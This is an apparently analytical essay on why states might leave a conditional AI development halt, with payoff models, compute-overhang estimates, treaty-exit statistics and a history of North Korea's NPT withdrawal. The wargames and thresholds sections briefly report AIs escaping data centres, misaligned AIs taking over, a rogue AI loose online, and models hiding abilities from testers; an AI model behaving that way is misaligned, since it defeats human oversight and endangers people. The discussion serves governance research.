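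### Why would a departing state give up its chips?

If the state keeps its chips, the notice period only delays the training. The other parties can use the time to negotiate, threaten sanctions or give notice themselves, so that nobody gains a head start, but the state can begin training once its withdrawal takes effect. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 100,000 of them would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and reach a hundred times the limit in roughly a month. Under a conditional halt, the state might be able to resume the paused run from its last saved copy instead of starting again.

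Scher and colleagues recognise that access to chips shortens breakout time, the time a state needs to build the forbidden capability after abandoning the limits. Their draft lets members keep chips under supervision so that people can go on using existing AI. If governments instead decommissioned the chips and the industry that supplies them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Article XV is meant to keep chips available to members while ensuring that any state that leaves would need a long time to rebuild. Nearly all its protective value therefore comes from the surrender of the hardware, and the 12 months mostly provide time for that.

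But a state that leaves in order to train AI needs those chips. Surrendering them would leave it worse off than staying, because members can still run existing models. A government that wanted to resume training would therefore have little reason to follow Article XV as written. It would more likely keep the hardware, with or without giving notice.

Some states might still comply. A small country that imports its chips could decide that keeping the hardware was not worth sanctions or an air strike. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter states outside the agreement, and the same pressure would apply to a state that had just left. Scher expects withdrawal to look unattractive because governments would adopt such an agreement only if they were already very worried about superintelligence. This reasoning is weaker for a conditional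 halt, which governments could join while only mildly worried. None of this helps much if the departing state is the United States or China, which already has many chips and which nobody can safely bomb.

The surrender duty could still be useful even if a state ignores it. The duty applies during the notice period, while the state is still a party, so a state that keeps its chips is openly breaching the treaty rather than lawfully leaving it. The breach would be fairly easy to observe, because inspectors would already know where the large clusters were. If none had moved by the third month, the other parties would have nine months' warning that the state probably meant to train. A conditional treaty could provide the same warning only if its parties registered their chips at the start, well before activation. Scher and colleagues mention more forceful options, such as chips that stop working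 without other parties' approval and data centres in third countries, but left both out of their draft.

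## Why might a state that signed want to leave once the halt begins?

A government that signed in good faith might still leave because it expects to win a race to superintelligence, or because it fears that a rival is about to start one. The fear is probably harder to deal with, since even a government that would much rather everyone stopped could leave because of it.

### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if a government prefers it in advance but would rather do something else when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened in between. In a standard example from economics, a government announces that it won't pay for defences on a flood plain, hoping nobody will build houses there. If people build anyway, the government would rather protect the houses than let them flood. Builders who foresee this will ignore the announcement.

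A government that signs a conditional halt gets many of the benefits before the halt begins, such as inspectors' access to a rival's laboratories and credit with voters who worry about AI. The large burden comes only once development has to stop, so the government may then want to leave. Other governments can foresee this when they sign, so they may trust the promise to halt less and quietly prepare to restart development.

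By the time the halt begins, a different government may also have replaced the one that signed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described such a case in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In his scenario, a US-China deal to slow AI has held for several years when a very pro-AI president takes office. Safety research has made real progress, and some American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments doubt it, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies to stop it, so the United States goes ahead. Everyone signed in good faith, but the new president weighs the risk differently and has some evidence to support that view.

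### A simple payoff model

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Suppose two states have halted, and if either leaves, the halt collapses and both race. To a state deciding whether to leave, racing is worth

(1 − p)[wW + (1 − w)L] + pD

The chance that the race ends in loss of control is p, and the state's chance of finishing first if it doesn't is w. Suppose that winning is worth W = 100 to the state, losing to the rival is worth L = −50, a disaster is worth D = −1,000, and staying in the treaty is worth 0 as long as the halt holds.

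A leading state with a 70 per cent chance of finishing first (w = 0.7) can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55 from racing if nobody loses control. If the chance of disaster is p, racing is worth 55 − 1,055p. This is negative only when p is above about 5.2 per cent, so the leader prefers to stay only if it thinks the danger is greater than that. A laggard with w = 0.3 always prefers to stay, because racing is worth −5 to it even with no danger.

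The leader's 5.2 per cent threshold depends heavily on how bad a disaster would be. A government that thought it could recover from one, and put D at −200, would race at any risk below about 22 per cent. The threshold also depends on how much each side loses by staying. If that loss is 20, the leader's threshold rises to 7.1 per cent, and the laggard now prefers to leave if the risk is below 1.5 per cent. The model leaves out the value of future cooperation with the other parties, which would favour staying.

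Kokotajlo similarly expects the side falling behind to want a deal more than the side in front. But that helps only if the side falling behind knows it is behind. With these payoffs, a state might gain from racing whenever it puts its chance of winning above one in three, and two states can easily both believe that. Two evenly matched states (w = 0.5) would each prefer to race if p was below about 2.4 per cent. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay on the AI Futures Project's proposals, doubts that China would see itself as losing, noting that it is behind in AI models but ahead in areas including electricity generation, batteries and industrial robots.

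### What if the rival is going to race anyway?

So far, a state that stays has got a working halt. Now suppose that the rival is certain to race whatever this state does, and that the danger p is the same whether one state races or two. A state that stays put will lose the race for certain, so staying is worth

(1 − p)L + pD

Joining the race is better than staying out by (1 − p)w(W − L), which is positive for any p below 100 per cent. With the numbers above, the leader gains 105(1 − p) by joining and the laggard gains 45(1 − p). Both therefore prefer to race, even though the laggard would always have kept to the halt if it had held. Even a government that puts the risk of disaster at 50 per cent would join, because staying out wouldn't protect it.

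In practice a government would be unsure what its rival would do. The table shows how likely a rival's breakout has to seem before leaving first looks better than staying. It assumes that a state cannot catch up if it stays and its rival breaks out.

| Chance of losing control in a race (p) | Leader leaves if it puts the chance of a rival's breakout above | Laggard leaves if it puts that chance above |
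|---|---|---|
| 2% | It leaves in any case | 36% |
| 5% | It leaves in any case | 56% |
| 10% | 35% | 72% |
| 20% | 65% | 85% |
| 50% | 90% | 96% |

At a 10 per cent risk, a leader that trusts its rival wants the halt to continue, but it would leave if it thought the rival had a 40 per cent chance of breaking out. The rival can reason in the same way about the leader, and each side's preparations to restart would make the other more nervous. Greater danger makes both sides more willing to stay, but however great the danger, either would leave if it were sure the other would break out.

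The table probably overstates the pressure to leave, because a state that discovers a breakout early could respond before it has lost. Inspections and notice periods are valuable here mainly because they make that early response possible.

The assumption that p stays the same is also doubtful, because a second racer could make both sides cut corners on safety. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10 per cent if only the rival races. With the same payoffs, the laggard does better to stay out if joining would raise the risk above about 14 per cent, and the leader does better to stay out if joining would raise it above about 19 per cent. A government might therefore stay out of a race already under way, but only if it believed that its own entry would make a disaster substantially more likely, which its military advisers would presumably dispute.

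### Activation pulls in both directions

In the model's terms, activation raises p, which favours staying, but it also raises the prize for winning, which favours leaving.

Suppose that before the trigger the leader put the risk at 2 per cent and wanted to keep developing AI, which a conditional treaty allowed. Then a safety institute finds that a new model can do most AI research by itself, and the leader raises its estimate to 10 per cent. If nothing else changed, racing would now be worth about −50 and the leader would stay. But the finding also suggests that whoever continues could soon dominate the world economy and perhaps its rivals' armed forces. If W rises to 300, L falls to −150 and D stays at −1,000, assuming a disaster was already about as bad as it could be, the leader's threshold rises from 5.2 per cent to about 14 per cent. The leader would then rather leave, even though its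 estimate of the risk has risen fivefold. The laggard still prefers a halt that holds, but it now has more to fear from the leader.

Whether reaching the threshold makes a state more wary of AI or more eager to build it depends partly on what the threshold measures. Evidence that a model has hidden its abilities from testers or tried to escape mainly suggests that people may lose control of it. A test of how much a model speeds up research mainly measures power, and many natural thresholds are of this kind. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A general in a rival state might see such a finding as a reason to speed up development.

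The leader would also be most tempted to leave near the beginning of the halt if it expected its lead to shrink. If its chance of winning fell from 70 to 50 per cent during the halt, for example, then at a 4 per cent risk racing would be worth about 13 at the start and −16 later.

### States may read the same evidence differently

Governments will disagree about p. Suppose a test result is five times as likely if a race would end in disaster as if it would be safe. By Bayes' rule, a government that had put the risk at 10 per cent should raise its estimate to about 36 per cent, while one that had put it at 1 per cent should raise it to about 4.8 per cent. That is just below the leader's original threshold, so the second government would still want to race, even though both had reasoned correctly from the same result.

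*Is it Actually a Deal?* compares warnings about AI with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can see it. An AI warning would be more like a panel of experts, known for disagreeing with each other, concluding that the missiles may have been launched. The essay criticises the AI Futures Project for not proposing a procedure for settling such disagreements. In the project's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree on a ban. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to propose, and that openness about research plus case-by-case bargaining would still be much better than what exists now.

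In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a contributor from a security research centre in Beijing reports that American and Chinese experts have kept up unofficial talks on loss of control and other AI risks, and that many on both sides have similar concerns. This makes scientists in the two countries less likely to interpret a test in wildly different ways. It is weaker evidence about the presidents and generals who would make the decision, because they have other concerns too.

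### Compute overhang

Unused chips and methods pile up during a halt, so the longer it lasts, the faster and more dangerous a race could be if it ends badly.

The clearest estimates come from an argument over "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly over perhaps a decade. Like a conditional halt, it stops the most dangerous software research just short of an intelligence explosion, but the world keeps building data centres.

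Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation, compares this to halting a fire at the city gates while filling the city with dry wood. In Plan A, the restrictions on software begin around 2030. Total computing power then grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. So if compute has grown by a factor of C, the speed-up is roughly

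5^(log₁₀ C)

| When the deal breaks down | Growth in compute (C) | Speed-up | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 600 | Less than a day |

These figures extrapolate a rough rule a long way, and other bottlenecks might slow progress well before an explosion could take only hours. But even at the 2033 figure, the other parties would have very little time to notice and respond.

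The software overhang increases the temptation to leave. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and governments ban the ones that look too dangerous. A state that broke the deal could use all the banned methods almost at once. More countries would also be able to try, because the necessary chips and knowledge would have spread. Forethought worries that each government, knowing that a secret project elsewhere could reach superintelligence within a week, would be tempted to go first. In the payoff model, this raises the perceived chance of a breakout and removes the time to react to one. A faster intelligence explosion should also be more dangerous, but that is a reason to stay only for a government that recognises the danger.

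The overhang could make a failed deal worse than no deal, depending on how dangerous AI already was. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly make matters worse. Forethought is more concerned about a world where the original risk was 10 per cent and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, because the deal could then cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. Kokotajlo thinks a breakdown would leave the world no worse off than no deal would have, partly because safety research would have advanced in the meantime. His view assumes that the parties would destroy each other's new data centres when the deal collapsed, which Forethought doubts.

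The obvious remedy is to stop adding chips as well. Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first, while letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then failed, a state that wanted to race would first have to build more hardware, which takes time. A ban would also be easier to reverse than a build-up, because governments could resume building chips, but few would agree to demolish data centres worth trillions.

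This has safety drawbacks as well as economic ones. Developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in readable English, but a shortage gives them more reason to adopt efficient designs whose reasoning people can't read. Kokotajlo gives the example of a safety method that needs ten times as much compute, which is a minor nuisance if compute is growing quickly but a severe handicap if it isn't. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm either, and a secret project can steal one more easily than a data centre. Kokotajlo nonetheless called the alternative very reasonable and said he would be happy with it.

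A ban on new chips also makes a conditional halt more expensive, which gives every party another reason to leave. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty avoids this expense because it has no provisions on chips. States could keep adding data centres to serve existing models throughout a halt, and the overhang would grow much as it does in Plan A. Scher and colleagues think their own halt might need to last for decades, which would give the overhang a very long time to grow.

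### Wargames

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 wargames in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Its team says that regimes of this kind often break down in these games. Kokotajlo gave more detail in the 80,000 Hours interview.

Most of the games began a few months before AI could automate AI research, with no agreement in place. About ten began with the United States and China having informally agreed to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average, though some still failed. In one recent game, the players capped the compute used for AI development but could not see how it was being used. They kept tightening the cap, and safety research progressed little over several years. Then a new American administration "let off the brakes", development sped up, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thought something like this had happened about twice. In another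 game, the AIs were safe, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

Some of the ordinary games are closer to a conditional halt, because the players stopped only after seeing danger. National leaders often reversed course after an incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and cooperated on a shutdown, though usually too late. Three or four games ended with an international shutdown largely in force and a rogue AI still loose on the internet. Even after a visible disaster, the United States, China or both were cheating in those games by running a small secret project on smuggled chips.

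In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they couldn't make the next generation safe and recommended a pause. This was something like a trigger, but the chief executives told the AIs to go faster, because otherwise a competitor would win.

The games are more useful for finding ways a deal could fail that its designers might not have thought of. The new administration is a good example, since nobody had to cheat or feel betrayed for that deal to end. The results shouldn't be treated as frequencies, because the counts are rough and from memory, ten games is a small sample, and the players know that nobody will really die. The organisers also wrote Plan A and chose the starting conditions.

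### What happened to companies' promises to pause?

The closest real case is a promise by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls too far behind.

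In May 2025, Anthropic kept the cheaper part of the promise by introducing stronger safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It has said that it applied them as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the cost to the company was reasonable.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer contains the general promise to pause. The new version promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed that it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and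 it would delay until its own safety was at least as good. The policy doesn't require a delay in the hardest case, when rivals are close behind and careless. A later revision, listed in Anthropic's version history (2026), makes clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this commits it to little.

The policy's main justification is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others go ahead, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave further reasons. The company's thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no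 longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had also turned towards competitiveness, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later levels.

Anthropic made the change before any pause was due. It wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, having to stop while others carried on, had not yet arisen but looked likely. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that its newest model did not cross the next threshold for AI research, but warned that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. A state could likewise leave a treaty when it saw the trigger coming. People dispute whether Anthropic broke its word. The company had always called the policy a living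 document, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything.

Other developers had earlier made their safety commitments depend partly on what competitors did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

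This fits the payoff model fairly well, since the promises weaken where a rival seems likely to race. But companies are an imperfect guide to states. Anthropic made its promise alone, and its own board could change it. A treaty would also bind competitors, which is the assurance Anthropic said it lacked, so the episode is better evidence against one-sided promises than against mutual ones. Governments can also survive losses that would bankrupt a company, and they can inspect and punish each other in ways that companies can't. On the other hand, a state that loses a race may fear for its independence, whereas a company loses money. And no authority can force the United States and China to stop together, as a government can with all the companies in its territory.

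States would have almost the same trouble with ambiguous thresholds as Anthropic has had. Their safety institutes would depend on much the same science of testing, and Anthropic struggled to reach a firm verdict on its own models even with full access and no foreign government disputing the results.

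## How often do states leave treaties, and what predicts it?

States rarely leave treaties. Between 1945 and 2010, they left about once for every 130 times they joined one. But staying in a treaty usually requires little sacrifice, so this rate is a poor guide to what a government would do once a halt began to restrict its AI development.

### Why the totals differ

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts 572 unilateral exits from multilateral treaties (those with three or more parties) between 1945 and 2010, or about 0.8 per 100 ratifications. In a unilateral exit, one state leaves while others stay bound. The data come from the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register where UN members must file their treaties, which lists 3,116 withdrawals of all kinds from multilateral treaties. Schmidt kept the 1,430 that states made between 1945 and 2010, and compared them with 74,255 ratifications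 of 2,579 treaties. The count of unilateral exits is much lower than 1,430 because many withdrawals were cooperative. The members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it together in 1991, for example, and states left the old world trade agreement because they were joining its successor.

Helfer found 1,547 exits between 1945 and 2004 against 32,021 ratifications, or 4.8 per 100. This is six times Schmidt's rate, although the number of exits is close to Schmidt's 1,430. Helfer included "housekeeping" exits, such as Australia's plan to drop three labour conventions that no longer served a purpose there. Helfer also included automatic exits. For instance, ratifying the 1973 convention on the minimum working age removes a state from older conventions on the same subject. The rest of the gap comes from the number of ratifications, probably largely because Schmidt's figure includes accessions, acceptances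 and successions (when a new state takes over an old state's treaties).

*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a University of Washington thesis by Bang-Jensen, reports the largest total, with over 4,800 withdrawals in the UN's archive of publicly registered treaties from 1919 to 2019. The count covers 35 more years than Schmidt's and is not limited to unilateral exits.

Other researchers count withdrawals from international organisations instead. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. They include only organisations with at least three member states, a founding treaty and a secretariat, which excludes New START, for example. The count depends heavily on this definition. In January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international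 bodies, but only six of them qualify, according to Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, which counts 18 earlier US withdrawals from such organisations. Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States ended its support for an international agreement or organisation.

| Count | Period | What counts as an exit | Exits | Rate |
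|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, unilateral exits | 1945–2010 | One state leaves a multilateral treaty and others stay bound | 572 | 0.8 per 100 ratifications |
| Schmidt, all withdrawals | 1945–2010 | Any recorded withdrawal by a state from a multilateral treaty | 1,430 | 1.9 per 100 ratifications |
| Helfer | 1945–2004 | Withdrawal from a multilateral treaty that has an exit clause | 1,547 | 4.8 per 100 ratifications |
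| Bang-Jensen | 1919–2019 | Withdrawal from a publicly registered treaty | Over 4,800 | – |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 1914–2022 | Voluntary departure from a formal international organisation | 387 | In 2% of country-years |
| Heinkelmann-Wild | 1945–2024 | The United States ends its support for an agreement or organisation | More than 160 | About 2 a year |

The rate also changes when it is measured as the share of treaties that at least one state has left. Helfer found 191 such treaties among the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent. Schmidt found withdrawals from 349 of 2,579 treaties, or 13.5 per cent. Schmidt's share is higher partly because the total leaves out treaties with no recorded ratifications. The share is also higher among older treaties, and 14 per cent of those concluded between 1945 and 1949 had lost at least one party by the time Helfer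 counted.

All these figures miss most of the ways a state could stop obeying a halt, because suspension, open breach and secret breach hardly appear in them. Only two of the 222 first exits in Schmidt's data broke the treaty's own rules on leaving, which suggests that states give formal notice when they leave lawfully but not when they cheat.

### What predicts exit

The subject of the treaty makes a large difference. Bang-Jensen found that states leave economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security treaties. Schmidt's figures allow a rough comparison, using only the first unilateral exit from each treaty:

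| Subject | Treaties | First exits | First exits per 100 treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights, including labour | 396 | 77 | 19 |
| Economics | 1,049 | 121 | 12 |
| Environment | 454 | 39 | 9 |
| Security | 244 | 9 | 4 |

This may be less encouraging for an AI halt than it looks, because "security" here includes treaties on narcotics, terrorism and policing. The category also excludes every two-party treaty, which leaves out nearly all the agreements in which Washington and Moscow limited their own nuclear weapons.

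Of the state characteristics that predict withdrawal, disagreement with other members has the best support. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a government is significantly more likely to leave an organisation when its preferences have moved away from those of the other members. Such a government likes the organisation's policies less and is less able to change them from inside. The second predictor is declining power. A state that expects to be weaker later has its best chance of forcing a renegotiation now, while a rising state can wait. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's summaries of this work give the direction of both effects but not their size.

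Both findings fit the payoff model, in which a government is more tempted to leave if it thinks the danger is small or expects its lead to shrink. However, these studies measure a country's overall power, and a state could be gaining power overall while losing its lead in AI.

The evidence is mixed on whether changes of government predict withdrawal. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, under Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under Trump and returned under Biden. It is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between withdrawal and nationalist or populist governments, most of which complain about organisations without leaving them. Heinkelmann-Wild similarly finds that US exits also happen under presidents who are not unilateralist. According to data supplied for the *Munich Security Report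 2025* (2025), some earlier administrations, including Clinton's, had reached the same level of withdrawals as Trump's first term. So a new president may well change policy on a particular treaty, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, but a president's general attitude to treaties is a weak predictor of which ones the country will leave.

Researchers also disagree about whether exits spread. Schmidt treats them as contagious and therefore bases the main analysis on first exits. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2024 paper, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, listed contagion among the main drivers identified in their earlier work. But their 2026 brief says that contagion between countries is not the norm, and that clusters tend to occur in periods of geopolitical turmoil or when one country leaves several organisations at once. Contagion is hard to separate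 from the effects of turmoil, because states that leave together have often experienced the same shock. I expect the distinction to matter less for an AI halt, since one major power's exit would itself be a shock to the others.

Treaty design may also matter. Bang-Jensen found that precise wording and delegation (giving an outside body authority over the parties) significantly raise the likelihood of exit, while procedures for settling disputes may lower it. A conditional halt would have both features that raise the risk, because it would set a numerical compute threshold and empower safety institutes to declare the danger. The evidence on delegation is contested, though. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority, but Dijkstra and Ghassim found no relationship. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who note that result, found none in their own tests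 either.

Bang-Jensen also separates "principled" exits, in which a state rejects what the treaty stands for, from "pragmatic" ones, in which it leaves to escape the consequences of a present or future violation. Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan are among the states most prone to leaving, even after allowing for how many treaties they join. Some of their exits are plainly principled. For example, states with strong women's rights were more likely to leave early twentieth-century labour conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protecting them. A government that left a halt treaty to resume AI training would be making a pragmatic exit, and a total that combines both kinds doesn't show how common pragmatic exits are.

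### Arms control treaties, counted one by one

The table lists 18 major arms control treaties that took effect after 1945 and counts formal withdrawals by date of notice, up to the end of 2025.

| Treaty | States that withdrew, with year of notice |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | North Korea (2003; its legal effect is disputed) |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | United States (2001) |
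| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | United States (2019) |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Russia (2023) |
| Open Skies (1992) | United States (2020), Russia (2021) |
| Ottawa landmine convention (1997) | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland (2025) |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Lithuania (2024) |
| Partial Test Ban (1963), Outer Space (1967), Seabed (1971), Biological Weapons (1972), SALT I interim agreement (1972), Threshold Test Ban (1974), START (1991), Chemical Weapons (1993), Strategic Offensive Reductions (2002), New START (2010), Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | None |

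That makes 12 withdrawals. The rate depends on what they are divided by:

- States have joined these treaties roughly 1,340 times, so there is about 0.9 of a withdrawal per 100 memberships, close to Schmidt's figure for all treaties.
- At least one state has left 7 of the 18 treaties, or 39 per cent.
- The United States and Russia (or the Soviet Union before it) each joined 15 of them. Together they have left five times, or 17 per cent of their memberships.
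- Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, two have left at least one treaty. Britain, France and China have left none.

The first rate is low mainly because most parties never had the weapons in question. The record of the great powers is more relevant to a halt that depends on the United States and China. China has not left any of these treaties, but this is weak evidence that it would stay in a halt, because it belongs to only five of them and none of the five caps the size of its nuclear arsenal.

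Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas stress that withdrawals from international organisations have not become more common, but ten of the 12 arms control withdrawals date from 2019 or later, after Helfer's and Schmidt's data end. The United States and Russia have together spent about 1,000 treaty-years in these agreements (one treaty-year is one state in one treaty for one year) and have made five exits, a rate of 0.5 per cent a year. The rate was about 0.1 per cent before 2019 and has been about 3 per cent since the start of that year. Dividing the period at 2019 exaggerates the contrast somewhat because there was an exit that year, but the contrast would be large from any nearby year.

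If two powers joined a treaty and each left independently at the long-run rate, the chance that at least one would leave within ten years would be about 10 per cent. At the recent rate, it would be about 46 per cent.

Even these figures leave out treaties that ended without a withdrawal. Of the list's seven bilateral agreements between Washington and Moscow, two ended by withdrawal, three expired, one was replaced by a later treaty, and one, the Threshold Test Ban, remains in force. A count of withdrawals also excludes Russia's suspension of New START in 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

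### The missing figure is exit when compliance is expensive

In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states' good record of keeping treaties is less impressive than it looks, because they mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The Seabed Treaty is a fair example, because it bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where few of its parties could have put them and none badly wanted to. No state has left it, but that isn't evidence that its parties would give up something valuable for a treaty.

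Even a demanding treaty has many quiet years. Let r be the rate of exit per treaty-year and q the share of treaty-years in which compliance has become expensive. If every exit came in an expensive year, the chance of exit in such a year would be

h = r / q

The table uses the long-run American and Russian rate of 0.5 per cent.

| Share of treaty-years that are expensive (q) | Chance of exit in an expensive year (h) |
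|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 2.5% |

The same record therefore fits both great powers that nearly always stay under pressure and great powers that leave half the time. The exit databases don't measure q, and historians would disagree about which years to include. If some exits came in years of little pressure, h would be lower than the table shows.

Looking only at known crises tends to overstate how often states leave treaties, because a crisis is easier to notice when somebody leaves. The count should also include cases where states kept their commitments. Japan and South Korea stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, and the United States spent tens of billions of dollars destroying its chemical weapons, finishing in 2023. These cases are imperfect evidence, since American protection made it easier for Japan and South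 Korea to go without nuclear weapons, and the chemical weapons had little military use left.

Exit rates are also biased downward because the governments most likely to leave a treaty often never join it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine convention, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. A conditional halt would probably attract more of these governments, because joining requires little of them until the threshold is reached.

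Threats to withdraw are rough evidence of how states behave under strain. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave international organisations. Tverskoi counted more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits across 73 regional organisations between 1945 and 2022. That is a much higher ratio of exits to threats, although the exits may not have followed the threats. Many threats are bargaining moves. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. A state might likewise threaten to leave a halt treaty to get better terms, but a state that wanted to train a forbidden model would have to leave or cheat.

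Military alliances may be a closer comparison, because the duty to help an ally usually applies only once a war begins. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2018 that states had honoured about half of the alliance commitments triggered by wars between 1816 and 2003, and only 22 per cent of those triggered after 1945. These failure rates are far higher than any of the exit rates, but the sample is skewed. Aggressors prefer to attack countries whose allies look unreliable, so the firmest commitments are seldom tested. An AI danger threshold wouldn't select for weak commitments in this way, which is a reason to expect a better record than 22 per cent, but it doesn't show how much better.

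## What happened when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It was already breaking the treaty's inspection rules when it first gave notice in 1993. It left, or tried to leave, in 2003, and the UN Security Council imposed no binding penalty until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon almost four years later.

### From the inspections to the first notice

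North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985. Members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites under a separate safeguards agreement, due within 18 months. North Korea took more than six years. KCNA (2003), its state news agency, blamed the delay on American nuclear weapons in South Korea.

Inspections began in May 1992, and by July the inspectors had found a problem with North Korea's account of its plutonium. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the details. North Korea had shown the inspectors some plutonium and the waste from making it, and said that both came from a single run in 1990 at the Radiochemical Laboratory in Yongbyon, a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. But the plutonium didn't match the waste, and neither matched the declared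 history of the fuel. North Korea might have made more plutonium than it had admitted. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms, and a bomb takes several kilograms.

The inspectors wanted samples from two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste. They had briefly visited one, a building under military control, and learned afterwards that it had an underground level they hadn't seen. North Korea replied that these were military sites with no nuclear role. On 25 February 1993 the IAEA's board called access to both sites "essential and urgent".

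Fifteen days later, on 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. It cited an American-South Korean military exercise and the board's demand for a special inspection. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, replied the same day that the inspection duties stayed in force during the three-month notice period. North Korea still refused to admit the inspectors. On 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

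According to an IAEA history on a United Nations website, the Council responded on 11 May by inviting North Korea to meet its obligations. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained. Meanwhile, the United States opened direct talks with North Korea, which agreed on 11 June to suspend its withdrawal, one day before it was due to take effect.

### The bargain and its collapse

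Those talks led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea would freeze its existing reactors under IAEA monitoring and remain a party to the NPT. In return, an international consortium would supply two modern power reactors by 2003, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

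The freeze on plutonium production lasted about eight years. But the IAEA never obtained the access it needed to settle the 1992 questions, and the reactors fell far behind schedule. In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. American officials said the North Koreans had admitted it. North Korea denied this, but in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a working enrichment plant.

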